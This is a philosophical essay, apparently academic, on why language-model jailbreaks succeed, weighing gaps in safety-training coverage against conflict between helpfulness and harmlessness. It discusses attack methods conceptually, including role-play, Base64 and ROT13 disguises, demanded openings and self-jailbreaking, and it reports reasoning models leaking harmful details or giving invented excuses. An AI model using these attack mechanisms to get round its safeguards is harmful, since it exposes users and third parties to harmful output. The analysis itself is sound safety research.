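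| Case | Data coverage | Distributional coverage | Representational coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, answered rarely | No | No | No |
| Dual-use request, answered often | Yes, if the data contain similar requests | Yes, if such requests often entered the data | Unclear |
| Plain request after reasoning training | Yes, if earlier safety training still counts | Yes, on the same condition | At the request, but less so during the reasoning |
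| Trained template, still effective | Yes, for some unfinished prompts | Yes, for the same prompts | Not shown |

Premise 2 is most vulnerable under data coverage. The unfinished prompts are the most reliable counterexample because the researchers chose the training data themselves. Self-jailbreaking has much higher failure rates, but it counts only if coverage persists through later training. Distributional coverage gives similar results, but it is easier to dispute which prompts had a real chance of entering the final dataset.

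Dual-use requests probably fall where helpful and harmful responses overlap on the map by Peláez-González and colleagues. Under representational coverage, though, it is unclear whether a model should represent them like the harmful requests it learned to refuse, because many dual-use requests are harmless.

Response coverage helps the defender most with self-jailbreaking, where the model reaches its answer through a kind of text that was probably missing from earlier safety training. It helps less with dual-use requests, because a model could have seen both the question and a suitable refusal many times and still have learned from labelers who disagreed.

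A defender can keep premise 2 by requiring that training reached the relevant point in the response, that later training did not undo its effect, and that it consistently favored refusal. The model probably does refuse in almost all cases that meet these conditions. But where there was also a real reason to help, consistently favoring refusal means that the developers had already decided which value should take priority and trained the model to follow that decision. Coverage defined this way includes having resolved the conflict, so the defender cannot use it to show that the conflict was irrelevant.

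## What each explanation explains

If every conflict jailbreak occurred in a coverage gap, in some nontrivial sense of coverage, that would establish only coextension, the weakest of the three conclusions. The reduction thesis also requires step 4, the claim that the gap explains the jailbreak and the conflict adds nothing to the explanation.

### From remedy to cause

The most natural argument for step 4 is that training a model on an attack stops the attack from working, so the lack of that training must have caused the jailbreak. In *Serotonin and Depression*, Lacasse and Leo (2005) criticized the same inference from cure to cause in psychiatry. Advertisements linked depression to a shortage of serotonin, and the indirect evidence was that drugs acting on serotonin relieve depression. Lacasse and Leo replied that aspirin cures headaches, but this doesn't prove that headaches come from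 too little aspirin in the brain.

A remedy can counteract a cause without removing it. In the log-odds model, the demanded opening works by strengthening the pull toward an answer, while the safety margin stays at 7. Extra training that raises the margin to 15 stops the jailbreak by outweighing that pull, but does not remove it.

Lacasse and Leo also point out that drugs with little effect on serotonin treated depression just as well in trials, which counts against a serotonin shortage as the cause. Researchers have likewise reduced jailbreaks in several ways, such as enlarging an existing safety update, giving the reference model a safer version of the prompt, and removing attention heads that favor continuation. None of these adds examples of the attack to the training data. If the success of a remedy showed that its absence caused the jailbreak, the absence of each of these would be a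 cause.

The aspirin comparison is unfair to the defender in one respect. A healthy brain contains no aspirin, but developers intend a chat model to refuse seriously harmful requests in every context, so missing safety training may be more like missing insulin. However, doctors can measure insulin instead of inferring a shortage from the fact that treatment works. According to Lacasse and Leo, nobody has established a correct level of serotonin to compare patients with. The defender has a similar problem, because calling the training deficient requires a standard for how much is enough, and that standard must be chosen without looking at whether the attack succeeded.

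### When an absence explains something

A successful remedy does support the claim that the model would have refused if it had received the training. Helen Beebee (2004), a philosopher, asks whether a counterfactual like this is enough to make an absence a cause. In her example, Flora usually waters her neighbor's orchids, then stops, and the orchids die. They would have lived if Flora had watered them, but also if a stranger on the other side of the world had, so the counterfactual test counts the stranger's omission as a cause too. Likewise, it counts the lack of safety training as a cause of a jailbreak, along with the lack of an output filter or a power cut.

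People blame Flora and not the stranger because Flora departed from what she normally did. In other cases they single out whoever broke a moral or legal norm. Beebee argues that such norms cannot determine what causes what. Developers are responsible for safety training, so a gap they leave in it stands out in the same way. Pointing to the gap is therefore a good way to identify who should fix the model, but it doesn't show that the gap contributed more to the harmful answer than the model's tendency to follow instructions did.

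Beebee's own position is more useful to the defender. She denies that absences cause anything, but she accepts that the orchids died because Flora did not water them. That explanation is true because the orchids would have survived with water. Step 4 is a claim about explanation, so the defender can likewise say that missing training explains a jailbreak without calling it a cause. But on this view, something else still causes the jailbreak. The causes include whatever made the model answer, and a full explanation has to mention them.

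The absence of a refusal signal can also be an effect of the attack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) describes a catapult held back by a catch. Releasing the catch launches the rock by removing what prevented the launch. Role-play may similarly remove the signal that prevents an answer. Chowdhury and colleagues found that the contrast between harmful and harmless requests was strong at the request but weak where the response began. If the role-play instructions suppressed the refusal signal between those two points, they produced the answer partly by doing so.

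### Which comparison the question assumes

Many explanations answer a question of the form "why this rather than that?" In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton gives the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years. The government's failure to store food may explain why India had a famine and other countries did not. Both were causes, but each explains the famine relative to a different alternative, which Lipton calls the foil. A cause can explain the contrast only if it differs between the two cases.

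*Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem* (Lavelle, Botterill and Lock, 2012) extends this account to absences. When one sailor gets scurvy and his twin doesn't, the first sailor's lack of fresh fruit explains the difference if the twin ate some. The 2023 tests by Wei and colleagues allow several such comparisons.

| Question | What the cases share | What probably differs |
|---|---|---|
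| Why did GPT-4 answer under role-play when Claude v1.3 refused? | The prompt | Training against harmful role-play |
| Why did GPT-4 answer in Base64 when GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't? | No Base64 requests in the safety data | The ability to read Base64 |
| Why did GPT-4 answer when told to avoid refusal wording, but not when the rules were inverted? | An unusual list of rules about wording | The direction in which the rules push |
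| Why did GPT-4 answer with a demanded opening when it refused the plain request? | The harmful request | Both coverage and the pull toward answering |

A coverage gap is a good answer to the question about role-play, though the two models also differed in other ways. It is a poor answer to the question about Base64, because both models probably had the gap. The obvious reason the two lists of wording rules had different effects is that one encouraged the kind of response that safety training had taught and the other discouraged it. That explanation depends on which way the rules pushed the model, though a defender of the coverage-gap explanation could say instead that safety training generalized to one list and not to the other.

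Many prompts outside the safety data produce no harmful answer. Wei and colleagues tested ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and vowel removal. Each disguise got harmful answers from GPT-4 on 16% of the 32 requests. With ROT13, 62% of the responses were unclear and 22% were refusals. With the vowels removed, 3% were unclear and 81% were refusals. If the safety data contained neither disguise, the same kind of gap led mostly to unclear responses in one case and refusals in the other. The gap therefore doesn't explain why a particular prompt produced a harmful answer, whereas a demand for an enthusiastic opening at least indicates which way the prompt pushed the model.

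The log-odds model gives a more exact answer when the foil is the plain request. Let x be the plain request and x′ the same request inside an attack. Because L = L₀ − m, the change in the log-odds of compliance is

L(x′) − L(x) = [L₀(x′) − L₀(x)] + [m(x) − m(x′)]

The first bracket is the increase in the reference model's pull toward complying, and the second is the loss of safety margin. In the earlier invented example, the plain request has log-odds of complying of −6. Three attacks can each raise this to +1, a 73% chance of complying, but they do so in different ways.

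| Attack | Increase from a stronger pull | Increase from lost margin |
|---|---|---|
| Demanded opening, margin retained | 7 | 0 |
| Mixture | 3 | 4 |
| Pure coverage gap | 0 | 7 |

Compared with the plain request, step 4 is true of the pure gap, false of the demanded opening, and about four-sevenths true of the mixture. But the defender may have a different foil in mind, such as the same prompt given to a better-trained model. If both models started from the same reference model, they have the same L₀, and only the margin can differ. The gap then explains the whole difference for every attack, including the demanded opening. However, this foil guarantees that result because it holds the pull constant. Comparing two prompts with the same margin would likewise guarantee that the pull explained the difference.

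Lavelle and colleagues describe a way to test such explanations, called difference closure, which involves supplying the missing factor and seeing whether the other outcome follows. For example, a housekeeper accused of killing a plant by not watering it can reply that a fatal disease would have killed it anyway. Kim and colleagues ran something close to this test when they trained a model to refuse unfinished prompts. For some kinds of prompt, the attack worked about as well afterward. The lack of such training examples therefore doesn't explain why the attack had worked on those prompts, although the lack of a more effective kind of training still might.

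### Prompts as triggers and training as structure

One could say that the conflict sets off the jailbreak and the gap makes it possible. This seems to fit the distinction between triggering and structuring causes in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* (Dretske, 2004). A triggering cause comes before an effect and regularly leads to it, and a structuring cause is what makes the trigger have that effect. For example, moving a mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the computer's hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

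In Dretske's terms, the prompt is a jailbreak's triggering cause and training is its structuring cause. That training includes both the training that taught the model to follow instructions and the safety training that did not generalize to the prompt. Wei and colleagues also appeal to a structuring cause when they separate competing objectives from the dataset, because they trace the conflict to the objective that developers optimize. Dretske's distinction therefore separates the attacker's contribution from the developer's, and the conflict arises partly from each.

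Theories of causation based on intervention give no reason to favor the gap either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes them as treating causes as means of changing their effects. In James Woodward's 2003 version, a factor is tested by whether changing it, without disturbing the others, would change the outcome. For the demanded opening, raising the margin by 8 would restore refusal, and so would lowering the reference log-odds by 8. The two factors differ in practice because an attacker can change the prompt but not the training.

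### The reverse reduction

One could also argue the reverse, that mismatched generalization is only a case of pressure to comply. In a pure gap the safety margin is zero, so L = L₀, and the model usually complies only if the reference model already favors complying. If the reference log-odds were −5, it would comply less than 1% of the time. So every mismatch jailbreak also requires something that favors an answer.

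Tests on base models support the first part of this argument. These models have had no safety training, so the gap is complete. In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*, the Qwen base model still refused almost every harmful request, while the Ministral base model refused fewer than a third. Whatever produced Qwen's refusals, each model's behavior without the later stage of safety training depended on its own tendencies.

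Wei and colleagues' own description of mismatched generalization includes a positive factor, because instruction following has to extend to the prompt. That factor combines the ability to decode a request with the tendency to do what it asks, and GPT-4 needed both to comply with Base64 requests. A model that cannot decode a request cannot answer it, which is why ROT13 produced so many unclear responses.

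However, a conflict requires something that opposes the pressure to answer. If safety training has no effect on a Base64 request, instruction following favors an answer and nothing opposes it. If this counted as a conflict, a model would also be in conflict whenever it answered a harmless question. The reverse reduction would then be trivial, just as the original reduction is trivial if coverage is defined as refusal.

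The two arguments do establish that the explanations are parts of one account of any single jailbreak, because each describes one side of the same comparison. Leaving unclear responses aside, a model is more likely to comply than refuse exactly when L₀ is greater than m. A conflict attack raises L₀ and a mismatch attack finds a context where m is small, but neither quantity determines the outcome alone.

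The explanations remain worth separating because the two quantities can change independently. Wei and colleagues expected new abilities to create new mismatches, and suggested that GPT-5 might follow instructions in ROT13, which GPT-4 could not do reliably. A ROT13 attack would then start to work without any change in the safety data. By contrast, an attack that tells the model how to begin its response needs no new ability.

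### Millière's case for conflict

Unlike the defender, Millière treats conflict between norms as the core mechanism of many attacks and unfamiliar contexts as only an aid. An attacker can exploit such a conflict by making refusal seem to have bad consequences, or by making the norm against harm seem irrelevant to the situation.

Millière sees a deeper fault behind the conflict, which is that preference training doesn't give a model the capacity to work out which objective matters more in the circumstances. People face conflicting duties too, and con artists sometimes exploit this, but people can usually stop and weigh those duties, especially when they are not rushed or overloaded. He argues that preference training instead strengthens separate dispositions to help and to avoid harm, and whichever one the prompt's wording activates more strongly determines the response.

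He concedes much of what the defender needs. He writes that attackers get models to favor one disposition over another "in out-of-distribution contexts", and in his conclusion he describes the prompts themselves as out-of-distribution. He also says the responses a model learns can be effective within the training distribution but generalize poorly beyond it. This is close to premise 2, the claim that refusal wins in covered contexts. But he rejects the view that the generalization gap is the main explanation.

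That ranking is hard to defend on general grounds. People call striking a match the cause of the flame and oxygen a background condition, though the flame needs both. Many philosophers think this choice reflects our interests. Others say the cause is whatever was abnormal, but people can disagree about what is abnormal in a jailbreak. A chat model's pull toward helping is always present, so the missing refusal looks abnormal, but gaps in a finite dataset are always present too, which makes the attacker's added pressure look abnormal.

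Millière argues more specifically that a far-fetched story is generally not enough for a successful attack. The same argument can apply to conflict between objectives. The well-known attacks that developers have patched still set helpfulness against harmlessness, so conflict is not enough either once training covers the prompt.

He also considers the objection that the model is fooled because it understands the world too poorly to see that the story is absurd. He replies that some effective stories are plausible, and that models show a sophisticated understanding of people elsewhere and can identify an implausible story when asked. This is a good reply to the claim that models lack knowledge, but it doesn't answer the reduction thesis, under which a model can know that a story is absurd and still lack the training that would make it refuse. Failing to apply existing knowledge in a new context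 looks like a generalization failure.

Explaining jailbreaks by a missing capacity to deliberate raises the same problem as the aspirin example, because it also explains them by an absence. Millière cites OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety policies before it answers. In initial results, OpenAI's o1 gave fewer harmful answers and made fewer mistaken refusals, which Millière says supports his argument. But the method also gives the model new safety training, including on what to do partway through a chain of reasoning. The improvement could come from better deliberation, wider training coverage or both.

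### Reasoning models since early 2025

Millière's evidence about reasoning models comes from o1 and DeepSeek R1. He found that R1's written reasoning sometimes included a safety concern, but its final answer was still harmful. In other cases the final answer was a refusal, but the reasoning had already revealed the harmful details. He also reports that 28% of attacks on o1 in the StrongREJECT benchmark succeeded when researchers used the most effective techniques.

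His claim that familiar attacks still work is now out of date for some leading models. Fixed templates almost never succeeded in the 2026 red-team study of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. This result doesn't show that deliberation solved the problem, because these models differ from R1 in many ways besides how they reason.

Other results support his view that reasoning alone is not enough. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reasons before it answers, yet it often failed against the combined techniques in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*. But that paper attributes the failure to mismatched generalization, so it only weakly supports the claim that conflict is the core mechanism. In Yong and Bach's 2025 experiments, further training on harmless reasoning problems made safety-trained models far more likely to answer plain harmful requests.

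Millière also suspected that what R1 wrote about safety had little effect on its final answer. The overwritten decisions in *ShallowDefend* and the invented excuses that Yong and Bach studied suggest that other models' reasoning did influence their answers, but could lead to the wrong conclusion.

A model that doesn't deliberate at length provides the most direct challenge to Millière's deeper diagnosis. After *HARC* trained Llama-3.1-8B to produce its harm and refusal signals together, persuasion attacks and nested fictional scenes almost stopped working. Refusals of harmless requests also fell, although he had argued that methods aimed at a model's internals make such refusals much more common. The model lacked explicit deliberation before and after this training, so that lack cannot explain why it answered before and refused afterward.

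Millière could reply that only deliberation would protect a model against conflicts that nobody has anticipated. But he also holds that attacks that don't exploit conflicts are generally much easier to stop, whereas the training reduced CodeAttack, which relies on disguise, the least.
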